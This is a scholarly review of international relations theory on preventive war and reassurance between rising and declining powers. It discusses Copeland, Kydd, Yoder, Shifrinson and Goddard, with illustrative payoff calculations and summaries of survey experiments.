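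Reviewers also dispute Copeland's claim that domestic politics in the state that starts a war is rarely the main cause. Fordham notes that assassinations and other pressures in Japan had helped select leaders who would not accept a lesser role for their country. Copeland replies that Japanese leaders still disagreed in 1941, and that those who wanted a deal with the United States prevailed through three rounds of negotiation that year. In *A World Safe for Commerce*, a review of the later book, Black likewise wants more attention to the sectional politics behind claims of national interest.

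Copeland and his critics disagree about Japan less than it seems, because he accepts that domestic politics in the supplying state can ruin the other side's expectations. He blames Congress for ruining the Soviet Union's expectations between 1972 and 1974. Whichever side is right about Japan, a state trying to reassure a trading partner would have to worry about its own legislature.

### Access as a form of reassurance

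If Copeland is right, a rising state that controls markets or materials can offer to keep trading with a declining one, which is more useful than declaring peaceful aims. The declining state only has to believe that trade will continue, not that its rival will always be friendly. That belief reduces the decline it expects and so weakens its motive for war. The offer can work only if the declining state's fears are largely about access to those markets or materials.

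An offer of access is a promise that a new government could withdraw, and the six developments listed earlier could overturn it even without a change of government. A single large trade deal would therefore do little by itself. Copeland expects the supplier to build a reputation as a good partner over time, and some statistical studies suggest conditions that would help. Morelli and Sonno cite Michael Mousseau's finding that trade does more for peace between countries with strong institutions for enforcing contracts. They also cite Patrick McDonald's work, in which low tariffs and a small state-owned sector make conflict less likely. In such economies many private firms benefit from open trade, so a leader who wants to close it will meet resistance.

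The supplier could also make a cut-off less harmful. In the example of X and Y, stockpiles or a second source of supply might keep Y's economy at 95 after a break, instead of 85. Seizing supplies by force would then gain Y nothing, however little it trusted X. But X would lose the leverage that, in Copeland's account, is its main reason for trading with a growing rival. A supplier that insists on keeping the power to punish its partner will find it harder to convince that partner that it will never use that power.

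The Japanese case also shows that access may only redirect a war. Copeland argues that President Roosevelt kept the oil embargo in 1941 because he expected Japan to use restored supplies to attack the Soviet Union, whose forces he needed to hold off Hitler. Shea asks what difference trade expectations made if Japan would have fought someone in either case. Copeland concedes that Japan was set on attacking either north or south, and says that his theory explains why the war was with the United States. That answer is reasonable as an account of Pearl Harbor, but it concedes a lot about reassurance, because an offer of oil that satisfied Japan would have endangered a third country, and so the United States had good reason not to make it.

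A second difficulty arises when the rising state is the one that depends on trade. In Copeland's view, China gained more from trade with the United States between 1985 and 2010, while the United States gained leverage over a growing power. China could not reassure the United States by offering access to supplies, the way the United States could have reassured Japan. It could only behave moderately to keep the trade going, and that trade made China stronger.

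Maass asks why the United States, or any state in the position of X, would agree to this. X gives up relative power now in return for leverage that will weaken as Y grows, and it knows that Y may change its aims. Gartzke similarly argues that if both sides foresee the same future, the one that expects to fall behind has reason to dislike the arrangement. Copeland replies that X gains years of cooperation from a rival that might otherwise have fought. He adds that trade is only one source of Y's growth, and that Y may run into domestic problems and never overtake X. This gives X a good reason to keep trading while the outcome is uncertain, but a weaker one once its leaders become convinced that Y will overtake them, which is when the risk of preventive war is highest in Copeland's earlier theory.

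## Can restraint today show what a state will want tomorrow?

Once the leaders of a declining state expect a rival to overtake them, whether they start a preventive war depends largely on what they think the rival will do with its lead. In signalling models, a state's type is its hidden aims. The simplest models have two types. A benign state would leave others largely alone once it was strong, while a hostile one would use its strength against them. The declining state has to infer its rival's type from behaviour, such as how the rival arms itself or whether it presses old territorial claims.

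### The dispute over reading intentions

Kydd makes the best-known formal argument that such inferences can work. He models a security dilemma, in which states with compatible aims may end up in conflict because neither trusts the other. A state is trustworthy if it would rather cooperate with a partner than exploit it. Before the important decision, a state can make a smaller gesture that leaves it somewhat exposed, which Kydd calls a costly signal. The gesture reassures if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take that risk for the sake of cooperation. It must be the right size, because an untrustworthy state would copy a trivial gesture, and even a trustworthy state would avoid a very dangerous one.

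In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientists Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model with laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of its predicted effects. But the basic model does not include a shift in power, so this support does not settle whether a rising state can reassure other states.

Charles Glaser, whose rationalist theory Copeland criticised, makes a similar case about arms. A state that wants only security can buy forces good for defence but poor for attack, accept arms control, or build less than it could afford. A greedy state would find these steps harder to accept because it would lose the means to take what it wants. Glaser thinks states should often choose restraint for selfish reasons, since an adversary that feels safer has less cause to arm.

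John Mearsheimer, whose worst-case view Copeland rejects, argues that no state can be certain of another's intentions and that misplaced trust is too dangerous. Sebastian Rosato argues that the evidence optimists rely on, including arms policies, membership of international institutions and democratic government, usually fits hostile aims as well as benign ones. He shares Copeland's worry that aims may change.

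A declining state can stay at peace without being certain what a rising state will want later. How much confidence it needs depends on what it could gain by fighting. The pessimists may therefore be right that restraint today cannot provide certainty, and still overestimate the risk of war.

### How much belief is enough

In the earlier two-period example, war now is worth 1.5 to the declining state, while waiting brings it 1 in the first period and at most 0.4 in the second. Suppose that only a hostile rival would hold it to that 0.4, while a benign one would leave it 0.8. If the declining state puts the probability that its rival is benign at *b*, waiting is worth

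1 + 0.8*b* + 0.4(1 − *b*) = 1.4 + 0.4*b*.

This is at least 1.5 when *b* is 0.25 or more, so a declining state can think its rival three times as likely to be hostile as benign and still have no reason to attack. If its military prospects were better and war now were worth 1.7, it would have no reason to attack only if *b* were at least 0.75.

Now suppose that the declining state starts with a belief of only 0.2. Waiting is worth 1.48, so it will attack unless something changes its mind. The rising state can perform a cooperative act, such as withdrawing troops from a border. A benign state would always do this, and a hostile one would imitate it with probability *m*. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, a declining state that sees the act should raise its belief to

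0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*m*).

The belief reaches 0.25 if *m* is 0.75 or less, so the act can prevent a war even if three out of four hostile states would have done the same. If only one in ten would have, the belief rises to 0.71.

These figures assume that the rising state's aims stay the same. Suppose a benign state has a 0.5 chance of turning hostile before the second period, perhaps because a new government takes power, and that hostile states never change. The declining state must then see at least a 0.5 chance that its rival is benign today to expect a 0.25 chance that it will be benign later, so *m* can be at most 0.25. If the chance of turning hostile exceeds 0.75, even conclusive proof that the rival is benign today will not prevent the war.

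Changing aims can also help a rising state, because hostile governments sometimes fall, although warnings about change usually concern changes for the worse. If a hostile state had a one-in-five chance of becoming benign, and a benign one had an even chance of turning hostile, a starting belief of 0.2 that the rival is benign would imply a 0.26 chance that it will be benign later. That would be enough for the declining state to wait, even without having seen any signal.

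### Why a weak hostile state behaves well

How often a hostile state will imitate a benign one depends on what it gains by pretending. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that a rising state has a special reason to pretend. While it is weak, it has to behave well towards stronger states whatever it wants, and open hostility would invite them to stop its rise. If it cooperates, it can keep growing and make its demands later from a better position. Its good behaviour may therefore reflect its weakness more than its aims.

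In the example, a hostile rising state could expect only 0.3 from a war now, but 0.6 later if the declining state let it grow, so being believed is worth 0.3 to it. Suppose a benign state values only the first 0.2 of the later stake. Peace gives it that 0.2, while war would give it a one-in-five chance of the 0.2 and a certain loss of 0.1, for an expected loss of 0.06. Being believed is therefore worth 0.26 to the benign state, slightly less than to the hostile one.

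In this case, an act of restraint that was equally hard for a hostile state and a benign one would not show which kind a state was, because the hostile state would be at least as willing to do it. A state would show more by giving up weapons that a hostile state would need for conquest but a benign one could do without.

If every hostile state copied the act of restraint, the declining state would learn nothing from it. If the declining state initially put the probability that the rising state was not hostile at 0.2, it would attack anyway, so imitation would not prevent war. At 0.3 it would wait anyway, so a hostile state could pretend every time, and peace would be followed in most cases by the exploitation that the declining state feared.

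Yoder also notes that, across models of reassurance, the greediest states consistently do not pretend to be benign. They want so much that they would rather pursue it at once, even if others then oppose them. The states most likely to pretend are those whose aims are dangerous but modest enough that they are willing to wait.

A state that is willing to fight over an issue while it is weak will be more willing once it is strong, so growing power makes its threats easier to believe and its assurances harder to believe.

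### Making pretence less profitable

A declining state can influence how often a hostile rival pretends to be benign. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder 2019) models a declining state that hedges by keeping up limited containment, short of war, while it is unsure of the rival's aims. A hostile rival then meets some opposition even if it cooperates fully, so it gains less from pretending and is more likely to show what it wants. Cooperation becomes better evidence of benign aims because fewer hostile states cooperate.

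To continue the example, suppose that the cooperative act leaves a benign state no worse off but leaves a hostile state worse off by 0.2, because it gives up the means to take something it wants. If the declining state would take the act as sincere, pretending leaves the hostile state with 0.4, compared with 0.3 from a war, so it pretends. Now suppose that containment will later reduce the rising state's outcome by another 0.15, however it behaves. Pretending then leaves the hostile state with only 0.25, so it does better to stop pretending, even though this leads to war. A benign state still prefers to cooperate, because it ends up with 0.05 instead of losing 0.06.

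Containment separates hostile from benign states here if it reduces the rising state's payoff by more than 0.1 and less than 0.26. If the reduction is smaller, hostile states still pretend to be benign, and if it is larger, benign states no longer have a reason to cooperate.

In Yoder's model, when a declining state hedges, the rising state's cooperation reveals enough about its aims to stop the declining state from escalating to preventive war, even when the shift in power is large. Preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that its rival's aims conflict with its own. This result contradicts the claim that preventive war is often unavoidable between states with compatible aims. The drawback is that benign rising states face containment too.

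In a later article, Yoder sees this pattern in relations between the United States and China. In the early 2000s China cooperated with US-led institutions, but a hostile China would have done the same to keep growing. American observers therefore could not tell whether China was hostile, and the United States hedged without going to war. This fits the model, though the United States had other good reasons not to attack a nuclear-armed country.

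Hedging is harder to sustain than the example suggests. The declining state must keep containing its rival even after becoming convinced that the rival is benign, when it would rather save the expense. If a hostile state expects the containment to end, it again has reason to pretend to be benign. Containment may also change the aims it is supposed to reveal. If it leads people in a benign state to see the declining state as their enemy, a later turn to hostility becomes more likely, and in the example no signal can help once the chance of that turn exceeds 75%. Copeland's trade-security spirals could begin this way.

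The later article also mentions an opposite approach, in which the declining state pulls back from a particular region. A hostile rival then has less reason to restrain itself there and may reveal its aims. The other states in the region would bear much of the risk. Schram and Yoder's *Putting Yourself Out There* argues that limited conflict can also make a rising state's assurances credible, and so prevent a larger conflict. Tactics that let states do each other moderate harm may therefore be less destabilising than policymakers often assume.

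### When benign states hold back

In the discussion so far, the benign state has always cooperated. Yoder argues that existing models make reassurance look easier than it is, partly because they leave out how much a benign state can lose by cooperating. A state can show military restraint by cutting its forces, passing up easy chances to expand, signing arms control agreements, or avoiding offensive weapons even when they are the more efficient choice. These steps can leave it vulnerable to third parties as well as to the state it wants to reassure.

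Signing an arms control agreement is a convincing signal of benign intent only if the agreement favours the other side, since a hostile state would also sign one that favoured itself. If defensive weapons are the more efficient choice, a benign state loses nothing by buying only those, but many hostile states would buy them too. Observers often cannot tell whether the leading weapons of a period are meant for attack or defence.

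Suppose a benign state risks the cooperative act only half the time. The act is then convincing enough only if *m* is at most 0.375, half the earlier limit. Benign states that hold back fare even worse, because a declining state that does not see the act lowers its belief that the rising state is benign to 17% or less, and attacks.

A benign rising state may also hold back because another state is already providing what it wants. In the late nineteenth century, Britain kept its markets open while the United States protected its own. British leaders found it hard to tell whether the Americans opposed an open world economy or wanted one but were leaving Britain to maintain it.

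Even an act that reveals a state's aims may reveal them on only one issue. Kydd has suggested that cooperation on trade can build the trust states need to cooperate on security. Yoder objects that states' aims may be compatible on trade but not on security. China might be pressing its claims in the South China Sea to obtain natural resources, strengthen its military position, control shipping or satisfy national feeling. The United States cares far more about shipping and the military balance than about the islands, so a hostile China would have reason to say that national feeling was its motive. Nazi Germany similarly presented its expansion in the 1930s as the reunification of ethnic Germans.

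The same ambiguity can make a benign state look dangerous. As it rose, the United States quarrelled with Britain over several issues in the Western Hemisphere, but these quarrels were poor evidence of its wider aims, which turned out to be largely compatible with Britain's. Yoder claims that a state usually finds it harder to prove its goodwill than its willingness to fight, but he does not conclude that reassurance is impossible.

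### Four ways for an act to be costly

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, classifies costs by when a state pays them and whether they depend on its later conduct. His own examples mostly concern threats. Applied to reassurance, the four kinds might look like this:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Effect of its later conduct | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Scrapping warships it has already built |
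| Reducible | Now | It recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Converting arms factories to make goods for its rival's market |
| Installment | Later | None | Paying every year for a jointly run border force |
| Tied-hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | Making a public promise that it would lose allies by breaking |

Tied-hands costs should suit a benign state best, because it never incurs them. But Yoder finds few pure examples in the literature on reassurance. Citing Fearon, he notes that such costs do little to bind future leaders, a serious problem when a rise takes decades. Hawkish voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival. Allies might, but only if they disapprove of the breach, are important to the state and could realistically leave. The same kinds of cost affect whether a state could show that it will not use powerful AI to threaten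 others, a problem that *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) addresses.

Quek tested whether each kind of cost makes a threat more believable. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults online and told them that Country X was threatening war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Each participant read about one kind of cost at one of three levels, and then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6. The average ratings were:

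| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied-hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs made the threat more believable than no cost did, but low ones did not. With installment costs, the difference between a high cost and none could have been due to chance. Only reducible costs, which a state can recover by keeping its word, also made the threat more believable when they were low. Low-cost signals may therefore achieve little unless the state can recover the cost in this way.

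The ratings for threats that cost nothing range from 3.11 to 4.45, although X's situation was essentially the same in all four cases. Wording alone seems to have shifted the ratings by more than a point, so comparisons between kinds of cost are less reliable than comparisons within one kind. Participants also judged only threats, and they might doubt a promise of restraint for reasons that do not apply to a threat, such as the growing power of the state making the promise.

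### Power, promises and past restraint

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, studied promises directly. In March 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to act as policy advisers in an imagined crisis set in 2025. China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader threatened action if the United States refused, but also said he looked forward to peaceful relations.

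The researchers randomly varied whether China or the United States had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept a 2020 agreement with Vietnam over other islands or pressed Vietnam for more. Respondents then judged whether China would challenge American forces even if the United States gave way.

On a five-point scale, Chinese superiority lowered belief in the assurance by 0.18, while a record of restraint raised it by 0.34. The record did not make China's threat less believable, and it made respondents about 13% less willing to resist the demand. A strong state can apparently gain from restraint without looking weak. However, belief varied widely, mostly for other reasons. The balance of power on its own accounted for less than 1% of the variation, and China's record for about 2%.

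The experiment does not resolve Yoder's objection about rising states. Respondents read about a stronger or a weaker China, but not about one whose power was about to grow. China was also much stronger than Vietnam, so weakness had not forced it to keep the agreement. Restraint towards a weaker neighbour may be better evidence of a rising state's aims than restraint towards the declining state, which the rising state has more reason to fear. Even so, a patient hostile state might treat its neighbours well because it knows others are watching.

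Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, measured what a state loses by breaking a promise of peace. This loss is a tied-hands cost, and a promise is worth little if the state would lose little by breaking it. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Some of them also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace. Since the build-up was the same either way, Takei could isolate the effect of the broken promise. Cebul and colleagues could not, because in their scenario, when China broke its agreement, it had also behaved more aggressively.

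The broken promise lowered belief in China's future commitments by 0.40 points on a four-point scale, and in Japan's by 0.16. The share of respondents who were likely to believe China fell by 18 percentage points. The share for Japan fell by 5 points, which could have been due to chance. Takei had expected this difference because Americans see China as a rival and Japan as an ally whose build-up might help them.

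The effect was weaker when Takei asked about support for the new policy, willingness to work with the government, and trust in the country's government and citizens. Only three of these eight comparisons showed a clear loss, and China did not appear to lose more than Japan. So a rival that breaks its word may lose credibility without losing much cooperation, which would weaken the penalty. Takei adds that the study shows a penalty for breaking a promise, but not whether the prospect of that penalty makes promises more believable.

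All three surveys questioned members of the American public, who do not decide whether to go to war. Cebul and colleagues cite research in which policymakers were more patient than the public and better at anticipating opponents, but they found similar results when they repeated their analysis on the respondents who most resembled policymakers. Quek cites a study by Yarhi-Milo, Renshon and Kertzer in which elites responded to costly signals much as the public did. The effects may therefore run in the same direction for leaders, but their size is uncertain. A short survey also does not reproduce the secret intelligence leaders have, their arguments with colleagues or the consequences they face if they make a mistake.

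### How far ahead leaders look

A declining state's choice also depends on how much its leaders care about the long term. David Edelstein argues in *Over the Horizon* (2017) that they often care more about the near future. Confronting a rising state requires sacrifices now, while cooperating with it brings immediate benefits, and the danger it poses is distant and uncertain. Leaders with short time horizons therefore tend to put the problem off, which gives the rising state time to grow.

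Suppose the declining state's leaders value the second period at a fraction *w* of the first. War now is then worth 0.7 + 0.8*w*, and peace with a rival they know is hostile is worth 1 + 0.4*w*. War is better only if *w* is above 0.75, so leaders with a lower *w* will wait even if they are sure the rival is hostile. If they are unsure, a much smaller discount can be enough to make them wait. With no discounting, they need to see at least a 0.25 probability that the rival's aims are benign. If *w* is 0.9, that threshold falls to about 0.17, so a declining state that puts the probability at 0.2 would wait without any signal.

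In *The Dark Side of the Future*, Tingley tested this logic with a laboratory game, played for money, that followed Fearon's model. One player proposed how to divide a resource, and the other could accept or reject the offer. A rejection led to a costly lottery in which the winner took everything, and the odds of winning changed during the game. Tingley varied how likely the players were to meet again.

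In many experiments, people cooperate more when they expect a longer relationship, but in Tingley's game a higher chance of further rounds led to more costly breakdowns, especially among experienced players. A player who expects to become weaker has more to lose from a longer future, and so has more reason to fight early. If policymakers are more patient than the public, they should also be more tempted by preventive war, although elections may make them less patient while they are in office.

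The players knew how the odds would change and how likely another round was, while governments have to guess. Tingley turned to the laboratory partly because researchers find it hard to measure how far ahead leaders look. This also makes Edelstein's argument hard to test on real cases. A government that waited may have been short-sighted, or it may have looked far ahead and judged its rival benign.

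Leaders who focus on the near term are less likely to start a preventive war, but they can leave their successors a harder problem. They have little reason to hedge against a rival's rise, so a hostile rival can pretend to be friendly without giving up much. Successors who look further ahead will then face a stronger rival and learn little about its intentions from its years of good behaviour.

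## When does a rising state have reason to hold back?

A rising state may treat a declining one well because it needs help against a third power, whatever its long-term intentions toward its partner. Joshua Shifrinson builds a theory on this possibility in *Rising Titans, Falling Giants* (2018). He studies how rising states treat declining ones, whereas most research on power shifts focuses on how declining states respond. He finds that rising states sometimes go to great lengths to keep declining ones strong. Before 1914, for example, German leaders made the survival of declining Austria-Hungary one of their highest priorities and backed it in its conflicts with Russia.

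In *Rising States, Declining States, and the Future of U.S.-Chinese Relations*, Shifrinson (2018) argues that a declining state's usefulness against other great powers determines whether a rising state supports it or preys on it, and that the declining state's military strength determines how far the rising state goes in either direction.

These two causes produce four strategies. Jeffrey Taliaferro defines them in a roundtable on the book, which Larson, in *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*, introduces:

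- Strengthening means working actively and consistently to sustain and improve the declining state's position.
- Bolstering means giving occasional help to stop the position from getting worse, without spending much or antagonising other states.
- Weakening means using limited methods to shift the balance of power gradually against the declining state.
- Relegation means trying to push it out of the ranks of the great powers by draining its resources and undercutting its position, using any means short of open force.

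| Is the declining state useful? | Its military | Predicted strategy | Shifrinson's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Weak | Strengthening | The United States towards Britain from 1947 |
| Yes | Strong | Bolstering | The United States towards Britain in 1945–46 |
| No | Strong | Weakening | The United States towards the Soviet Union in the 1980s |
| No | Weak | Relegation | The United States towards the Soviet Union in 1990 |

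A military counts as strong if it can deter an attack or inflict unacceptable losses on an attacker. The theory predicts that a rising state will give less help to a useful state with a strong military than to one with a weak military. A well-armed partner can defend itself, and it may draw the rising state into its own conflicts. Once the partner's forces collapse, the rising state has to step in before other powers divide the partner up or win it over.

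Usefulness depends on four conditions, and Shifrinson expects support when all of them hold:

- Other great powers may threaten the rising state's continued growth.
- The declining state's location allows it to help against them.
- The declining state could recover economically and militarily.
- Some political group within the declining state wants to cooperate with the rising one.

Location matters because a declining state near the rising state's other rivals can draw more of their attention, as Shifrinson explains in *The rise of China, balance of power theory and US national security* (2018). The rising state may also make concessions to keep the declining state from joining those rivals.

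### Reassurance without a message

This kind of restraint reveals little about the rising state's aims, since a hostile state that needed a partner would also hold back. It can still remove the motive for preventive war. A declining state can estimate how useful it is to the rising state partly from things it can observe, such as the strength and location of the rising state's other rivals.

In the earlier two-period example, a rising state that sets the terms keeps 0.8 of the second-period stake and leaves the declining state only 0.2. Suppose the rising state also faces a third power and would gain 0.5 from the declining state's help, which the declining state can provide only if it keeps 0.6 of the stake. Leaving it that much gives the rising state 0.4 plus 0.5, or 0.9, which is better than 0.8. Waiting is then worth up to 1.6 to the declining state, while war now is worth 1.5. The declining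 state therefore has no reason to attack, even though the rising state has promised nothing and may be as hostile as before.

But the third power may itself decline, or settle its differences with the rising state. If the probability that the rising state will still need help in the second period is *r*, the declining state can expect at most

1 + 0.6*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*) = 1.2 + 0.4*r*.

This is at least 1.5 only when *r* is 0.75 or more. With these invented figures, a declining state would do better to attack now if it sees more than a one-in-four chance of losing its usefulness. The partnership may even hasten that loss, because if the two states defeat the third power together, the declining state helps to remove its partner's reason for restraint.

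Shifrinson's theory implies that if China keeps rising and Russia keeps declining, the United States should at some point support Russia as a counterweight to China. Wohlforth, another contributor to the roundtable, asks when that point would come, or whether it has already passed. A declining state faces the reverse problem of predicting when a supportive partner will turn on it, which shows how hard *r* would be to estimate.

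A rising state is also unsure what threats it will face, and Taliaferro argues that this gives it reason to hedge. It might preserve a declining state as insurance against a future rival, or prey on it to prevent its recovery. The ability to recover therefore protects a declining state only as long as the two have a common enemy, and after that it puts the declining state in danger.

### The declining state's power to hurt

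A declining state that is no longer useful to a rising one has to rely on its own military strength for protection. Shifrinson expects the rising state to probe cautiously as long as the declining state's forces remain strong, and to avoid direct challenges that might cause a crisis or a war. If those forces give the declining state a good enough chance of surviving a later war, it can wait rather than start a preventive war, even if it doesn't trust the rising state.

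The same forces may also make a war now look winnable. The most dangerous case is a declining state that is still strong, is no longer useful to the rising state, and expects its strength to fade. On Shifrinson's account, it can foresee that the rising state will go from weakening it gradually to relegating it once it can no longer resist, so it has reason to fight before then. By the time relegation begins, it will usually be too weak to start a war with much hope of winning. A rising state that moves slowly to avoid an immediate war therefore does not remove its rival's fear of what comes later.

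In *The rise of China, balance of power theory and US national security*, Shifrinson notes that a rising state could make preventive war more likely by assertively challenging declining states. Under his theory, a rising state therefore has another selfish reason to hold back while its rival can still fight.

Some steps that look like restraint can make the declining state's position worse. Shifrinson describes American arms control in the 1980s as an attempt to shift the military balance by having the Soviet Union give up more than the United States. A declining state that signs such an agreement may end up more afraid of the future, even if both sides keep to it. Arms limits can reassure a declining state only if they leave it able to defend itself after the rising state has grown.

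Nuclear weapons provide only part of this protection. Taliaferro points out that the United States turned to relegation in 1990 although the Soviet Union still had nuclear forces that could retaliate after an attack. Those forces could deter an invasion of the Soviet Union, but they did not preserve its influence in Central Europe once its conventional forces were leaving. In 1991 the United States eased its pressure, partly because it feared the nuclear arsenal would not be secure if the Soviet state collapsed.

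A declining state may not know whether its rival values it. A strong army will reduce the help it receives if the rival does value it, but may be all that prevents relegation if the rival does not. Giving up an army it needs is usually a worse mistake than keeping one it doesn't, so a cautious state will keep its forces, even though paying for them may slow the recovery that would make it a more attractive partner.

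### When there are only two great powers

Shifrinson's theory is bleakest for declining states in a world with two great powers. The declining state cannot be useful against a third power because there isn't one, and as Larson notes, the rising state would benefit from eliminating its declining rival. On Wohlforth's reading of the theory, the rising state should keep taking power from a rival that cannot resist, even if the rival is cooperative and its decline is already making the rising state safer.

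In this same situation, Copeland expects a declining state to need the least military advantage before it attacks. Together, the two theories imply that a declining state has the least reason to expect restraint from the rising state when it has the best opportunity to start a war.

Shifrinson is nevertheless fairly optimistic about the United States and China. In 2018 he wrote that Japan, Russia and India might challenge China, which could give it reason not to prey on the United States. To be useful to China, the United States would have to be willing to cooperate with it against those states, but at the time it was organising a coalition against China. If those states fail to keep pace and only the United States stands between China and regional or global dominance, he thinks China would naturally have an incentive to prey on the United States. He still expects China to proceed cautiously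 in that case, because the United States had important military advantages and an economy large enough to sustain strong forces.

This forecast would reassure American leaders only if they expected those forces to remain strong, and Copeland's theory is about leaders who no longer expect that. The two views are compatible if a state can lose its overall lead but keep enough strength to inflict heavy losses on an attacker. In that case, the rising state could best offer reassurance by leaving the declining state's defences intact.

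A rising state may also have reason to hold back because predation can backfire. Taliaferro traces Russia's interference in Ukraine and its disinformation campaigns in Western democracies to long-standing resentment over how the Cold War ended. Relegation removed the Soviet Union from the great powers, but it could not guarantee that Russia would stay weak. Larson argues that treating a declining state with respect and giving it some chance to lead can reduce its desire for revenge, and that this takes fewer resources than rebuilding its power. The risk of revenge thus gives the rising state a selfish reason for restraint that does not depend on a third power. However, predation brings immediate gains and the revenge may take decades, so leaders who care mainly about the near future would give this argument little weight.

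Trade might also make a rival worth preserving, because a rising state that depends on selling to its rival would lose by ruining it. Shifrinson (2020) argues in *Partnership or Predation?* that usefulness and military strength explain better than economic interdependence or ideology how the United States and the Soviet Union treated Britain after 1945, and how the United States later treated the Soviet Union. This evidence covers only two rising states, both in the twentieth century, and leaves open whether trade could restrain a state that depended on it more heavily.

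### Doubts about usefulness

Shifrinson maintains that judgements of usefulness reflect real conditions, not just leaders' beliefs. Stacie Goddard questions this in the roundtable. Shifrinson counts a declining state as useful only if it is politically available as a partner, and Goddard notes that, by his own account, Britain became less valuable to the Soviet Union because its government changed. The rising state's outlook also matters. Goddard argues that Japan is a valuable ally to the United States when American leaders see China as a serious threat, but not when they see it as fairly harmless.

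Shifrinson's fourth condition, a political group that favours cooperation, allows for some of this. But it concerns politics in the declining state, while Goddard's example of Japan shows that the rising state's view of its enemies can also change. If she is right, a declining state has to look beyond geography and military forces to judge how useful it will be to the rising state, and predict whom that state's future leaders will fear. This brings back much of the uncertainty about intentions that the theory seemed to avoid.

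The theory also treats each state as a single rational actor. Larson objects that leaders may have different goals from the officials below them. Shifrinson relies on internal memoranda to show that the United States set out to exploit Soviet decline, but lower-level officials usually write such memoranda, so they may not reflect the leaders' goals. Larson contrasts the memoranda with an account by Philip Zelikow and Condoleezza Rice, who worked on the National Security Council at the time. They describe President Bush and his secretary of state, James Baker, as trying to help the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev succeed.

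Wohlforth and Taliaferro find the documents more persuasive. Wohlforth sees officials who reasoned about power in private, whatever liberal language they used in public, and Taliaferro thinks the private record is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two superpowers' ideologies were converging. Zelikow and Rice had served in the government they described, which is a reason to treat their account with caution. But a government can try to help a foreign leader and exploit his country's weakness at the same time, and that mixture does not fit easily into the four strategies.

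Domestic politics could also make the theory's predictions fail as a state grows. In a note to his article on China, Shifrinson acknowledges that growing power may allow nationalist or expansionist groups to dominate a country's politics. Such a government might prey on a state it would do better to support. Even a declining state that fully understood its own usefulness would have to worry that the rising state's leaders did not recognize it.

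Larson and Goddard also complain that it is often unclear which strategy a state is following. The difference between support and predation lies in the rising state's goal, which its actions may not reveal. Shifrinson counts Stalin's decision to stay out of the Greek civil war as support for Britain, whereas Larson thinks Stalin wanted Britain to respect Soviet interests in Poland in return. Scholars still disagree about this even with access to archives, and a declining state interpreting such an act at the time would have even less evidence.

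### Justifying a rise

In *When Right Makes Might* (2018), Goddard offers her own explanation of why some rising states meet resistance and others do not. *The Authors Respond* (Goddard 2020) starts from the common view that great powers accommodate a rising state if they think its ambitions are limited, and contain or confront it if they think it wants to overturn the existing order. Goddard argues that, to judge those ambitions, great powers pay close attention to legitimation, the reasons a rising state gives for what it wants.

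Goddard argues that if a rising state can justify its claims by existing international rules and norms, established powers are likely to conclude that it will preserve the order as it grows. They are likely to see a threat if its claims conflict with those rules. Goddard bases the argument on case studies of the United States, Prussia, Germany and Japan.

Such justifications are hard to make because a rising state has to satisfy several audiences. Foreign governments want to hear that its aims are limited, while nationalists at home may want more ambitious aims. Goddard argues that successful appeals are "multivocal", meaning that different audiences can interpret the same words differently.

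An appeal also needs a receptive audience. Goddard says the established power is receptive when it is "institutionally vulnerable", meaning that it believes the system of rules it favours is under attack. It is then more interested in a rising state's reasons and more likely to accept them as evidence of that state's aims. The same anxiety can make it overreact to language that breaks the rules. She attributes the growing tension between the United States and China after 2014 to more nationalist Chinese rhetoric and an American sense that the liberal order had become more fragile. China's language about the Belt and Road Initiative, by contrast, was arguably still consistent with liberal norms.

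A hostile state can also learn to justify its actions in terms of the existing order's norms. Ambiguous appeals are especially useful to it because they can reassure foreigners while promising expansion to nationalists at home. Goddard explains why established powers tolerate some rising states, but a state that wins tolerance through such appeals may not deserve it. She also thinks the United States and China are unlikely to go to war, at least deliberately, because a great-power war would be so destructive. Her argument therefore bears more directly on containment and rivalry than on preventive war, although a state that sees its rival as illegitimate will probably expect worse treatment from it later.

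Goddard and Shifrinson could both be right, since she explains how the established power reacts and he explains what the rising state does. But they disagree about what a change of language can achieve. Suppose a rising state begins to justify its claims by appealing to widely accepted rules, while the balance of power and its other rivals stay the same. Goddard would expect an established power worried about those rules to become more accommodating, while Shifrinson would expect the rising state to go on supporting or preying on that power as before.

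Goddard's and Shifrinson's predictions differ most when there are only two great powers. Goddard argues that the rising state can still win tolerance if it describes its aims in terms its rival accepts. Shifrinson expects it to prey on that rival as far as the rival's military strength allows, so a declining state that believed the description might let its forces run down and invite the relegation it feared. When there are several great powers, Shifrinson argues that a rising state has reason to support a declining one it needs as a partner, but Goddard would expect the partner to resist its rise anyway if the rising state makes claims the partner considers illegitimate.

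## What does the historical record show?

Great powers have often let a rival overtake them without starting a preventive war, but peace alone does not show that the rival reassured them. In the two-period example, the rising state could prevent a war by making waiting worth more to the declining state than the 1.5 it expected from fighting now. But if both states had nuclear weapons, war might be worth only 0.5, and the declining state would wait whatever the rising state did. A historian who found friendly gestures in the archives might then credit them with a peace that the weapons had secured. Distance, a weak army or dependence on the rival's money can also prevent war and lead to the same mistake.

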